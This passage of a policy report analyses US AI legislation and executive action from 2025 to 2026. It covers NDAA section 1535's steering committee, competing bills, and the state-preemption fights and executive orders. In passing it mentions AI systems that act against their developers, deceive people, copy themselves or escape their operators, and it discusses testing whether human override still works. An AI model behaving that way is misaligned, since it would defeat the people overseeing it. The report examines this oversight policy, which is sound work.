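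The vote was 231 to 196, according to Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). The House bill left out three measures on foreign access to advanced American chips, which would have affected what companies could sell. Moolenaar's section, by contrast, assigned tasks only to the government.

An office chosen by the secretary of defense would have visited AI companies, read their safety frameworks and assessed whether they could protect their models from theft. It would have identified China's leading AI researchers and data centres, and the best ways to disrupt Chinese projects. It would also have assessed the danger from "misaligned" AI, meaning systems that act against their developers' intentions, and run wargames on AI emergencies. One clause required an evaluation of a hypothetical, highly secure, Pentagon-led project to build advanced AI. The US-China commission had recommended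 a similar "Manhattan Project" ten months earlier, but Moolenaar wanted the idea studied before anyone funded it.

The Senate passed its defence bill in October, and negotiators from the two chambers published a compromise on 7 December. The same week, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* reported the name, members and tasks of the committee the compromise would create. Congress enacted the compromise, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the section on the committee.

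The table compares Rounds's bill, the House section and the law. Section 1626 had the same purpose as S. 2604, though its wording may have differed in places.

| | S. 2604 | House section 235 | Section 1535 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Initiative on studying advanced AI, national security, and strategic competition | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
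| Definition of AGI | Potential to match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks | None; AGI is one kind of "advanced AI", along with systems that match experts in key areas | None |
| Chairs | Deputy secretary of defense and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | None; the secretary picks a lead office | Same as S. 2604 |
| Members | 13 named officials, including the chairs, and others the secretary chooses | Not specified | Same as S. 2604 |
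| Tasks | Five | Ten | Six |
| Form of report | Unclassified and public, with an optional classified annex | Not specified | Same as S. 2604 |
| Recipients | Congressional defense committees | The two armed services committees | Congressional defense committees |
| Deadlines | Committee by 1 April 2026; report by 31 January 2027 | First report within 90 days, then every 180 days | Same as S. 2604, plus a meeting at least every three months |
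| Sunset | 31 December 2027 | Ten years after enactment | 31 December 2027 |

### What changed on the way

The law follows Rounds's structure. Both S. 2604 and section 1535 call the Navy's second-ranking officer the "Vice Chief of Staff of Naval Operations", but the correct title is vice chief of naval operations. Because the two texts share this mistake, the negotiators almost certainly worked from the Senate's list.

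The law omits Rounds's definition of AGI but still uses the term in four of the six tasks. It leaves the committee to define AGI, and that choice could largely decide what the report concludes. DefenseScoop, reporting on a bill with no definition, borrowed one from IBM under which AGI matches people "across any task". A forecaster would expect such a system later than one that matches people at most tasks, so the same evidence could support a finding that AGI is near or that it is remote, depending on the definition. Rounds's wording was also unclear about when a system has the "potential" to match people, but it would have given Congress a consistent definition for comparing this report with later ones.

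The final text also covers more than AGI. Rounds had asked for a strategy for adopting AGI, but the law requires one for the "risk-informed adoption, governance, and oversight of advanced or general purpose artificial intelligence", without defining "advanced" or "general purpose". Because of this wider scope, the committee cannot dismiss the subject by finding that AGI does not exist. It could also devote most of the report to software the Pentagon already uses.

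S. 2604 had called only for "ethical and policy guardrails". The law adds technical guardrails and requires an assessment of whether people can override the AI. The guardrails need to preserve only "appropriate" human decision-making, and only "to the extent practical", so an officer who finds human review too slow could cite either phrase. The law omits Rounds's suggestions for paying for AGI, which included loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments. Those might have led the Pentagon to propose ways of financing AI companies, which would have interested other committees.

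Some of these changes may already have been in section 1626, and the bill texts contain no explanation for them. The missing definition is perhaps the easiest change to understand, because the negotiators had a whole defence bill to finish and little reason to settle the experts' argument over what AGI is.

Less of Moolenaar's section became law. The law doesn't require visits to AI companies, wargames, an explicit inquiry into misaligned systems or an evaluation of a Pentagon-led AI project. Congress also dropped regular reporting. Under the House version, the first report would have been due in March 2026 and another about six months later, so members would have had two before the single report under section 1535 arrives. The first would have covered only staffing and aims, but Congress would have learned from it whether anybody had started work.

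The law is still stronger than its closest predecessor, a provision in the fiscal 2021 act that only allowed the secretary to set up a steering committee on emerging technology. Section 1535 requires one, sets a date and orders the department to publish the unclassified part of its findings.

### What the report has to contain

Section 1535 requires a report on the steering committee's "findings" about its six tasks, but not recommendations for legislation. Only one required item, the "broad resource requirements" for funding, personnel and infrastructure, bears directly on Congress's own decisions. House section 235 would have gone further, requiring policy and resource recommendations for Congress as well as the president, and a list of possible gaps in the Pentagon's legal authority.

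The deputy secretary of defense can still propose a law in the report, but the Office of Management and Budget would have to clear it. Leaving out such a proposal is legal and easier. A member of Congress who wants legislative advice will probably have to ask for it at a hearing.

The deputy secretary has no duty to include dissenting views in the report, unlike the chairman of the Joint Chiefs when he gives advice under the Goldwater-Nichols Act. If the Army's vice chief thinks a model is ready for use and the undersecretary for research does not, the report may give Congress only an agreed position.

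The report is due the day before the formal deadline for the president's fiscal 2028 budget. The budget will have been largely settled by then, so the committee's figures can influence it only if officials share them months earlier. The figures would still reach the armed services committees in good time for the next defence bill, and the appropriations committees receive the report as well.

The six tasks are so broad that the department could answer them all in general terms, as it did with the Quadrennial Defense Reviews. The text sets no standard for a good answer, but a reader can judge each answer by whether an official could act on it.

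The committee's first task is to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, and for reducing their risks. If a company offers the Pentagon a model that can plan and carry out a cyberattack without supervision, the policy should specify which tests the model must pass before a programme manager connects it to a classified network, who can refuse permission and who can overrule the refusal. The policy also needs a baseline date, because Congress did not say when a system counts as "existing". A model more advanced than anything available in December 2025 could be in everyday use by the time the report appears.

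The committee must also forecast, "across multiple time horizons", the technologies that could lead to AGI. The law's list includes world models, which predict how an environment will change; agentic algorithms, which pursue a goal over many steps; and neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware patterned on nerve cells. The committee must also consider cognitive science, new chip designs and infrastructure. A page on each would meet the requirement but be of little use to members, who need dates and probabilities, along with the observations that would make the committee change them. The AI commission gave none of these in 2021 when it put AGI decades away, so readers had no agreed way to tell whether the estimate had failed. If the experts disagree, the report should publish the range of their estimates. A one-in-ten chance of AGI within three years might justify emergency planning even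 if the average estimate is 15 years.

The assessment of adversaries must cover their technology, operations and military doctrine, including any pursuit of AGI. The law names no country, but Basumallik and colleagues expect China to be the main subject. Good intelligence analysis would separate three easily confused questions: whether China's leaders want AGI, whether Chinese companies have the chips and electricity to build it, and whether the armed forces could use it. Moolenaar's section is a useful checklist because it covered the leading Chinese developers, the critical data centres, the best ways to detect a secret project and Chinese attitudes to safety. Much of the detail belongs in the classified annex, but the public part could still state each conclusion and how confident the analysts are, so that outside specialists can challenge it.

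The law also requires the committee to examine how putting advanced AI into the Pentagon's networks might affect future commanders, from a technical, doctrinal, training and resourcing perspective. The committee could best do this by following particular jobs from start to finish. If an AI system drafts the daily plan for an air campaign, for example, the committee could ask how long a commander has to check it, what her staff does if the connection fails, and whether junior officers who have never written such a plan by hand would notice a bad one. Exercises can answer questions like these, which a general statement that AI will speed up decisions would leave open.

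The adoption strategy is the longest task and the most clearly useful to appropriators. Congress wants it to include guardrails, an assessment of human override, resource needs and measurable goals. The guardrails should list the decisions that AI may not make, because "appropriate" human involvement could mean almost anything. For override, the committee should report tests of who can stop the system, how quickly, and whether the stop still works if the system has copied itself or is acting through other software. The resource section should give yearly figures, even if they are ranges. The goals should be ones a budget committee can check, such as "test every advanced model before operational use by 2029", rather than "become AI-ready".

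Finally, the committee must analyse how adversaries could use advanced AI, including AGI, and develop defences against those uses. It could match each threat with a response, a cost and a responsible official. A foreign AI system that searches for flaws in military software requires a different defence from one that feeds false data to American targeting systems. Some of the most likely targets, such as banks and power companies, are outside the Pentagon's control, but the committee should still identify them in its report.

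This task doesn't cover the danger that an American system could escape its operators' control without any adversary being involved. The committee can address that danger under risk mitigation or human override, but no task explicitly requires it to. Section 235 would have required an assessment of "uncontrolled or misaligned" AI, including systems that deceive people or help to improve themselves, and of whether the government could detect early signs of trouble. A report could comply with section 1535 and still omit the risk that worries many AI researchers most.

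### Who pressed for the provision

The names of Rounds and Moolenaar are on the two texts, neither of which would have slowed down an American company. Rounds came to the subject through the Senate's AI forums and Moolenaar through competition with China, but both wanted the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI as well as plan for its dangers.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that it "helped shape both House and Senate versions" of section 1535 and that the final section draws on each. It describes its role in other provisions differently. It claims only to have "directly advocated" for one on the security of AI purchases, and to have helped one on testing AI models survive negotiations. These distinctions make its claim about section 1535 look more considered. But the page doesn't identify a sentence the group wrote or a member who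 accepted its advice, and it wrongly says that the secretary of defense leads the steering committee.

The advocacy group's claim to credit still needs confirmation from someone in Congress. It may well be true, since few congressional staff are specialists in AI and they have good reason to accept drafting help. But advocacy groups also have an incentive to claim credit, because donors like to see results.

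### Should the Pentagon do this?

The best reason to give the Pentagon this job is that its officials will have to act on the findings. They will buy advanced AI, connect it to weapons and networks, and defend against other countries' AI. The committee includes the department's chief financial officer and the second-ranking officers of the armed services, who together can redirect money and personnel. It can also use secret intelligence that a university or civilian commission would struggle to get.

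A deadline may also help. Basumallik and colleagues argue that programmes in the department compete fiercely for its leaders' attention and that a report owed to Congress could force them to prepare for AGI. But they also point out that the law gives the committee no staff or budget of its own, that the committee might meet only three or four times before the report is due, and that busy members could send subordinates who have no power to settle disagreements. Congress kept the committee in place for 11 months after the report, when it could put its findings into practice, but required only quarterly meetings in that period.

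Critics object to the Pentagon studying AGI at all. Improve the News' *NDAA Bill Proposes Pentagon AI Futures Committee for AGI Preparedness*, a page from a news aggregator that sets opposing views side by side, summarises their argument that AGI is a "dangerous distraction" from the country's real competitive strengths. Soldiers already use AI that makes errors, and on this view, studying a hypothetical machine takes up time that the vice chiefs could spend on those errors.

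Other sections of the same act address present systems. They require security rules for the Pentagon's AI, ban products from the Chinese company DeepSeek and set up a team to assess the AI models the department uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Critics have a better argument about the deadlines, because the Pentagon must report on future systems before it has to finish assessing its current ones. The assessment team has until June 2027 to finish its testing framework and until January 2028 to assess the main systems, as Basumallik and colleagues record.

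That is a good reason to bring the testing deadline forward, but a weaker one to abandon the AGI report, which costs little and could be valuable even if AGI is unlikely soon. Armed forces routinely plan for wars they don't expect to fight. The planning would also be useful if AI stopped well short of AGI, because a rule for testing powerful models before use applies whether or not anyone calls them general.

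Jurisdiction is a more serious problem. AGI could put millions of people out of work, concentrate economic power in a few companies or help criminals make biological weapons. The Pentagon has little expertise in unemployment or economic concentration, and limited authority over any of the three risks at home. Its report will go to the defence committees, which do not write labour law or set rules for commercial AI. Members of other committees can read the public part, but it will be organised around commanders, adversaries and military budgets.

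The committee's membership is also narrow. Section 1535 names no civilian agency and omits the undersecretary of defense for policy, who normally has to approve autonomous weapons. The secretary may, but need not, add representatives from inside the department and from regional innovation centres, some of which bring in companies and universities. The committee's duties also conflict, because it must both plan for the department to adopt advanced AI and judge the risks of doing so. Officials who have promised faster adoption may be reluctant to publish reasons for delay.

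A military committee can still answer the military part of the question, but Congress ordered no civilian study to go with it. Part of the reason is that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT has been in the annual defence bill, as Kraus (2026) observed in the Lawfare article *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The AGI provision became law the same way, in an act of 1,259 pages, so the work went to the department that the defence bill governs.

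### The Hawley-Blumenthal alternative

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a civilian route when they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. Their bill would have required the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme for advanced AI within 90 days of enactment. The department is a reasonable choice because it runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has secure buildings, powerful computers and scientists used to testing dangerous things in secret.

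The bill covered systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Their developers would have had to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over information that could include code, training data and model weights. Anyone who deployed such a system without complying would have faced a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would have tested the systems for dangers including loss of control and use by hostile states or terrorists, and reported the results to their developers.

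Under the bill as the senators wrote it, a developer would have had to participate before releasing a system, but could have released it even if it did badly. The bill was milder than the one Senator Romney's group had introduced in December 2024, which would have let an official prohibit a release.

The bill left stricter rules for Congress to set later. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary of energy would have had to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, based on the test results, and update it every year. The plan would have included proposals for standards and licensing. The department would also have had to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, up to and including nationalisation. The programme would have ended after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

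Hawley and Blumenthal therefore asked for evidence from the companies' own systems and advice on what the law should be, both of which section 1535 lacks. If Congress had enacted their bill on the same day as the defence act, the energy secretary's plan would have been due in mid-December 2026, after most of a year of testing models and about seven weeks before the Pentagon's report. The Pentagon's committee can ask companies for information, but section 1535 gives it no power to demand any.

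The design had drawbacks. Like the threshold in Romney's bill, its computing threshold could miss efficiently trained models, and the secretary could not have changed it without Congress's approval. A government copy of a company's model weights would also give spies another copy to steal. 90 days is very little time to hire testers, write contracts and prepare secure facilities, even for a department with national laboratories.

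The bill's larger difficulty was that it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Congress has not enacted it. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had introduced his own bill earlier that month to let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules.

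## 2025 and 2026: the White House's own recommendations

Hawley and Blumenthal wanted officials to test advanced AI and then advise Congress on permanent rules. President Trump got most of his advice on AI from within the executive branch and decided himself what to pass on to Congress. Between July 2025 and October 2026 he issued a national AI plan, a short set of recommendations for legislation, several executive orders and a national-security memorandum. Only a few of these documents contained requests to Congress.

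The process usually starts with an order or memorandum that gives an adviser a subject and a deadline. The adviser reports to the president, who can act on the advice without Congress, recommend a law or do nothing. No law requires the adviser to report to Congress, so no committee has a right to see the result. If the president wants a law, the draft goes through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) like any other.

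### The AI Action Plan

Three days into his second term, Trump told his advisers to write an action plan for AI within 180 days. The White House published it in July 2025 under the title *Winning the AI Race*. It has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security*. The White House's later fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes the plan as "identifying nearly a hundred Federal actions".

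Agencies could begin most of those actions with their existing powers and money. Trump signed two related orders the same month, one to stop the government from using AI models with ideological biases and one to promote exports of American AI technology. The plan also recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's renamed AI Safety Institute, test the most capable models for national-security risks. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported that by May 2026 the center was signing voluntary agreements with developers for tests on cybersecurity, infrastructure, and biological and chemical weapons.

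The plan is a statement of policy, so agencies can ignore its recommendations without breaking the law. The plan suggested that agencies keep federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules. Trump turned that suggestion into an order five months later, after Congress had twice declined to override state AI rules.

### The December 2025 order on state AI laws

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which is called preemption. By 2025 several states, including California and Colorado, had passed AI laws, and large technology companies wanted Congress to replace them with one national standard.

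Republicans first included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in that summer's budget bill. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were again circulating language to preempt state AI laws, and Trump urged Congress to put a single federal standard in the defence bill or pass it separately.

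Attaching the measure to the defence bill was attractive because the bill was almost certain to pass, but the measure had just lost by 99 to 1 and could reduce support for the bill. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters that the defence bill was not the best place for the measure. Negotiators left it out of the compromise they published on 7 December.

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 four days later. The text in the Federal Register sets these tasks:

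| Task | Who is responsible | Deadline | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form a task force to challenge state AI laws | Attorney general | 10 January 2026 | Nobody; it acts through the courts |
| Evaluate state AI laws and identify "onerous" ones | Secretary of commerce | 11 March 2026 | The public, with referrals to the task force |
| Deny some broadband money to states with such laws | Secretary of commerce | 11 March 2026 | The states |
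| Explain when federal trade law overrides state rules on AI output | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 11 March 2026 | The public |
| Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws | The public |
| Review whether other grants could carry similar conditions | Federal agencies | None | Nobody named |
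| Prepare a recommendation for legislation | The president's advisers on AI and on science | None | Nobody named |

The last task was the only one that called for a law, and the only task assigned to a named official that had no deadline. The advisers were to recommend a national framework that would override conflicting state laws, but they could not propose overriding state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centres, or the states' own purchases of AI. These exceptions probably reflect the vote in the Senate. A senator might accept one national rule for AI developers but would find it much harder to vote against a state's child-safety law.

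The White House released its legislative framework on 20 March 2026. It runs to four pages and has seven themes, according to National Law Review. It favours national uniformity, prefers existing agencies to a new AI regulator, and would leave the courts to decide whether companies may train models on copyrighted work. The framework states aims, but members of Congress had to write the bill themselves, whereas the AI commission had sent them finished statutory text for much smaller changes.

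The framework has little that a defence committee could use. On security, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a recommendation to "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns" in consultation with industry, but a committee could agree to that without deciding what the concerns are.

Officials were slow to carry out the rest of the order. The Justice Department formed its task force in January, but by May the Commerce Department's evaluation, the FTC's statement and the FCC's proceeding had all stalled. On 1 July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed statement that federal law overrides a state law such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

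By then Colorado had replaced the act. Governor Jared Polis signed a milder version on 14 May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have helped to change the law without any act of Congress, but they were not the only cause, since Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original act once.

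### Preemption in Congress, 2026

In March the White House and House Republican leaders planned to add preemption to a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. This was the third attempt to attach preemption to a bill about something else.

In June, House members Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill on AI itself, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the bill would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems, but not how people use them. In exchange, the largest developers would accept federal duties for the same period.

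Those duties would apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained the most powerful models. Each would publish a safety plan and hire a licensed independent auditor every six months to check its compliance. The plan would have to address catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, with $300 million over three years.

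The draft therefore covered loss of control, which Romney's bill had not required tests for. An unnamed safety group still thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers covering risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect state laws that apply to businesses generally, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors or the states' own purchasing. On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published an explanation of the bill that called for "floor preemption", under which federal law overrides weaker state laws but not those that protect people more.

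As of December 2026, Congress still has not passed a general override of state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it expires, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House less friendly to the White House's version.

### The arguments for and against an override

Trump's order argues for preemption mainly on grounds of competition, saying that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, especially for start-ups, and that the United States is in a race with its adversaries. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has also warned that a patchwork could disrupt innovation at a critical time. Another argument concerns democratic control. A developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule on training affects customers in Texas who had no vote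 on it. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, adds that delay makes an override harder because states keep passing differing laws.

Opponents worry that a national standard would replace strong state rules with weak ones or none. EPIC called the March framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". States have also been willing to act while Congress has not. Basumallik and colleagues note that California and New York have enacted reporting rules for developers of the most advanced models. These are among the few binding American rules aimed at such companies.

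The point about start-ups is a fair objection to a state law that applies to every business with a hiring algorithm. It is much weaker against rules for frontier developers, which can afford lawyers in all fifty states. The effect on national security depends mainly on what Congress would put in place of the state rules. An override with audits and fines, as in the June draft, could give federal officials better information than they have now, but cancelling the state rules without replacing them would leave officials knowing less.

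The federal floor Trahan now wants would meet the opponents' main objection, but it would give up most of what the companies were asking for. California could still go further than the federal law, and developers would still have to follow California's law. Someone, probably a judge, would also have to decide which of two different rules is "more protective". For example, a state that requires fewer reports but publishes all of them might have a good claim that its rule is more protective.

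### The June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity

In early May 2026, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model, officials worried about how fast such a model could help attackers exploit software flaws. The administration considered requiring developers to get clearance before releasing some frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines.

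The White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony for an AI executive order in late May, then cancelled it. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes an overnight campaign against the draft by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a regulatory "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a similar order on 2 June. It asked companies for about a month of early access to their models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

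The tasks in Executive Order 14409 are set out in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026):

| Task | Who leads | Deadline | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the defence of national-security and Pentagon networks | Committee on National Security Systems; secretary of defense | 2 July 2026 | Nobody named |
| Issue directives for civilian networks and widen access to defensive AI tools | Secretary of homeland security | 2 July 2026 | Civilian agencies, states and infrastructure operators |
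| Form a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws | Secretary of the treasury | 2 July 2026 | Companies that take part |
| Look for grant money for AI that detects software flaws | OMB | 2 July 2026 | Nobody named |
| Create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities | Treasury, National Security Agency, Homeland Security | 1 August 2026 | Developers, where appropriate |
| Design a voluntary scheme for early access to models | The same three | 1 August 2026 | Developers |

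The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer that joins the scheme gives the government access to its model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

A test of what a model can do avoids the main weakness of a computing threshold, but this test covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service notes that major developers may decline to take part and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

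The order does not ask Congress for a law or require anyone to send it a report. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*. He had a point, since several of the tasks resemble those in Biden's 2023 order. However, Trump asked developers to cooperate, whereas Biden had required them to report their test results.

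The administration has also used compulsion, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider this episode alongside the voluntary scheme. A company deciding whether to volunteer knows that the government may have other ways to put pressure on it.

### The June 2026 national-security memorandum

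On 5 June Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, his counterpart to Biden's 2024 memorandum. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", and to ensure the systems they adopt are reliable, steerable and controllable. It also directs the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency to help companies secure their data centres through measures such as joint testing and information sharing.

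The memorandum gave the secretary of defense and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to review and update their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly adopt new models from several suppliers. These instructions do not require Congress to act.

The Pentagon team that Congress ordered to assess AI models must also write guidelines for buying them. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear how, or whether, the department would coordinate the two efforts. If the memorandum's review kept to its schedule, the Pentagon had faster procedures for buying models about eight months before its standard method for assessing them was due. Officials can still test each model in the meantime, but the department would not yet have agreed on the criteria for passing.

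### The September 2026 orders

Trump signed two more executive orders on 29 September 2026, after a lunch with technology executives at the White House. Executive Order 14434 tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The change covers reports and policy documents, but older regulations and contracts can stay as they are. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints the order in full and links the change to poor public opinion of AI, citing a poll in which 71 per cent of people wanted stricter guardrails.

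The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to send the president draft legislation defining super intelligence, with any changes needed in existing laws. It does not require the president to publish the draft or send it to Congress. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the new term covers exactly what the old one did until Congress changes the law. The existing definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set, such as software that recommends films.

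Researchers generally use "superintelligence" differently, to mean a system far more capable than any human. The difference could make the Pentagon's AGI report confusing, because Section 1535 covers "advanced" AI and AGI, while the department must now avoid the term "artificial intelligence" where it legally can. A member of Congress who reads that the Army is adopting "super intelligence" will need a footnote to tell whether this means a scheduling tool or a system far more capable than any human. A new statutory definition could resolve the ambiguity if it distinguished the two.

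The other order creates America.gov, a website where people can ask for federal services in plain language. The General Services Administration will run it with OMB. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* notes that both orders rely on existing executive powers and create no comprehensive system of regulation.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

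On the same day, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for them, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026).

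Like the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the accord relies on outside auditors. But the draft would also give the auditor full access to a company's records, staff and systems, and would enforce its requirements with fines. A company that breaks the accord risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure. Those risks may matter a good deal to a firm that sells to the government, but they depend on the president's interest in the subject. The accord could still help Congress, because a year of voluntary audits would show which checks are practical enough to write into law.

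On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton leads it. He is a lawyer and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission who became director of national intelligence in August, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

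The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to recommend what role the federal government should play. It will also examine how agencies learn of AI-related hacks, breaches and other failures, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Its charter calls for better responses under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. That wording steers the group away from new laws, but the group can hardly recommend a role for the government without considering whether new laws are needed. Clayton told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", so he is likely to judge any proposed rule partly by whether it slows American companies down.

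The group's report is due on 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement, one day after the Pentagon's. Michael helps lead the group, and section 1535 also puts the holder of his office on the Pentagon's steering committee. This overlap could keep the two sets of officials from contradicting each other. It could also lead the Pentagon to leave the harder questions to the president's report, which Congress has no right to see. The group's four leaders all hold posts that need Senate confirmation, so committees can at least invite them to explain their findings.

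### What a president can do without Congress

These measures include two main requests to Congress, one for a national framework that overrides state AI laws and one for a new legal definition. The White House may not have sent the second. The June order, the memorandum, the accord and the new task force rely on powers the executive branch already has. They can also make legislation seem less urgent, because a member who would rather not vote on AI can point to a testing scheme, an accord and a task force and say the matter is already being handled.

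Executive action has the advantage of speed. Trump's May draft became a signed order within weeks, while Obernolte and Trahan's proposal has spent six months in Congress. A president can also direct agencies, decide what they buy and set priorities for prosecutors.

The president cannot appropriate money. Executive Order 14409 makes its tasks "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the Treasury did not specifically request funds for the clearinghouse in its fiscal 2027 budget, so it has to pay for the work with money Congress has already provided. The plan to withhold broadband money from states is also limited, because Congress set the terms of that programme and the president can add conditions only where the law allows.

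The president cannot create a new crime either. Trump told the attorney general to prioritize existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud when criminals use AI. Prosecutors can use those laws against someone who sends an AI agent to break into a hospital's network, but not against a company merely for releasing a powerful model without testing it. That is why Romney and his colleagues had to write a new offence into their bill.

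An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The president can ask a court to strike the law down, and an agency can argue that an existing federal statute overrides it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said in May that Congress is "where preemption authority ultimately lies".

The next president can undo all of this, as Trump did with Biden's 2023 order. But a president would have to ask Congress to end the Pentagon's steering committee early, because section 1535 is a statute.

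## 2026: carrying out section 1535

Section 1535 gave the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, until 1 April 2026 to set up the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Basumallik and colleagues found no public document up to 30 June showing that the committee had been created or had met, and nothing published by early December appears to show whether Hegseth set it up.

This is weak evidence that the Pentagon missed the deadline. Hegseth could have created the committee with an internal memo, and the law doesn't require him to tell anybody. The AI commission had to announce its meetings after losing in court, but this committee would not, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials. A signed charter or a list of attendees would settle the matter. Anyone can request these records under the Freedom of Information Act, although the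 Pentagon can take months to answer and may black out parts.

The department publicises some of its other AI groups. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) names the two captains who lead a team that helps military units use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models. But that team needs units to know it exists, whereas a committee of senior officials can work without publicity.

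### What two of its members told Congress

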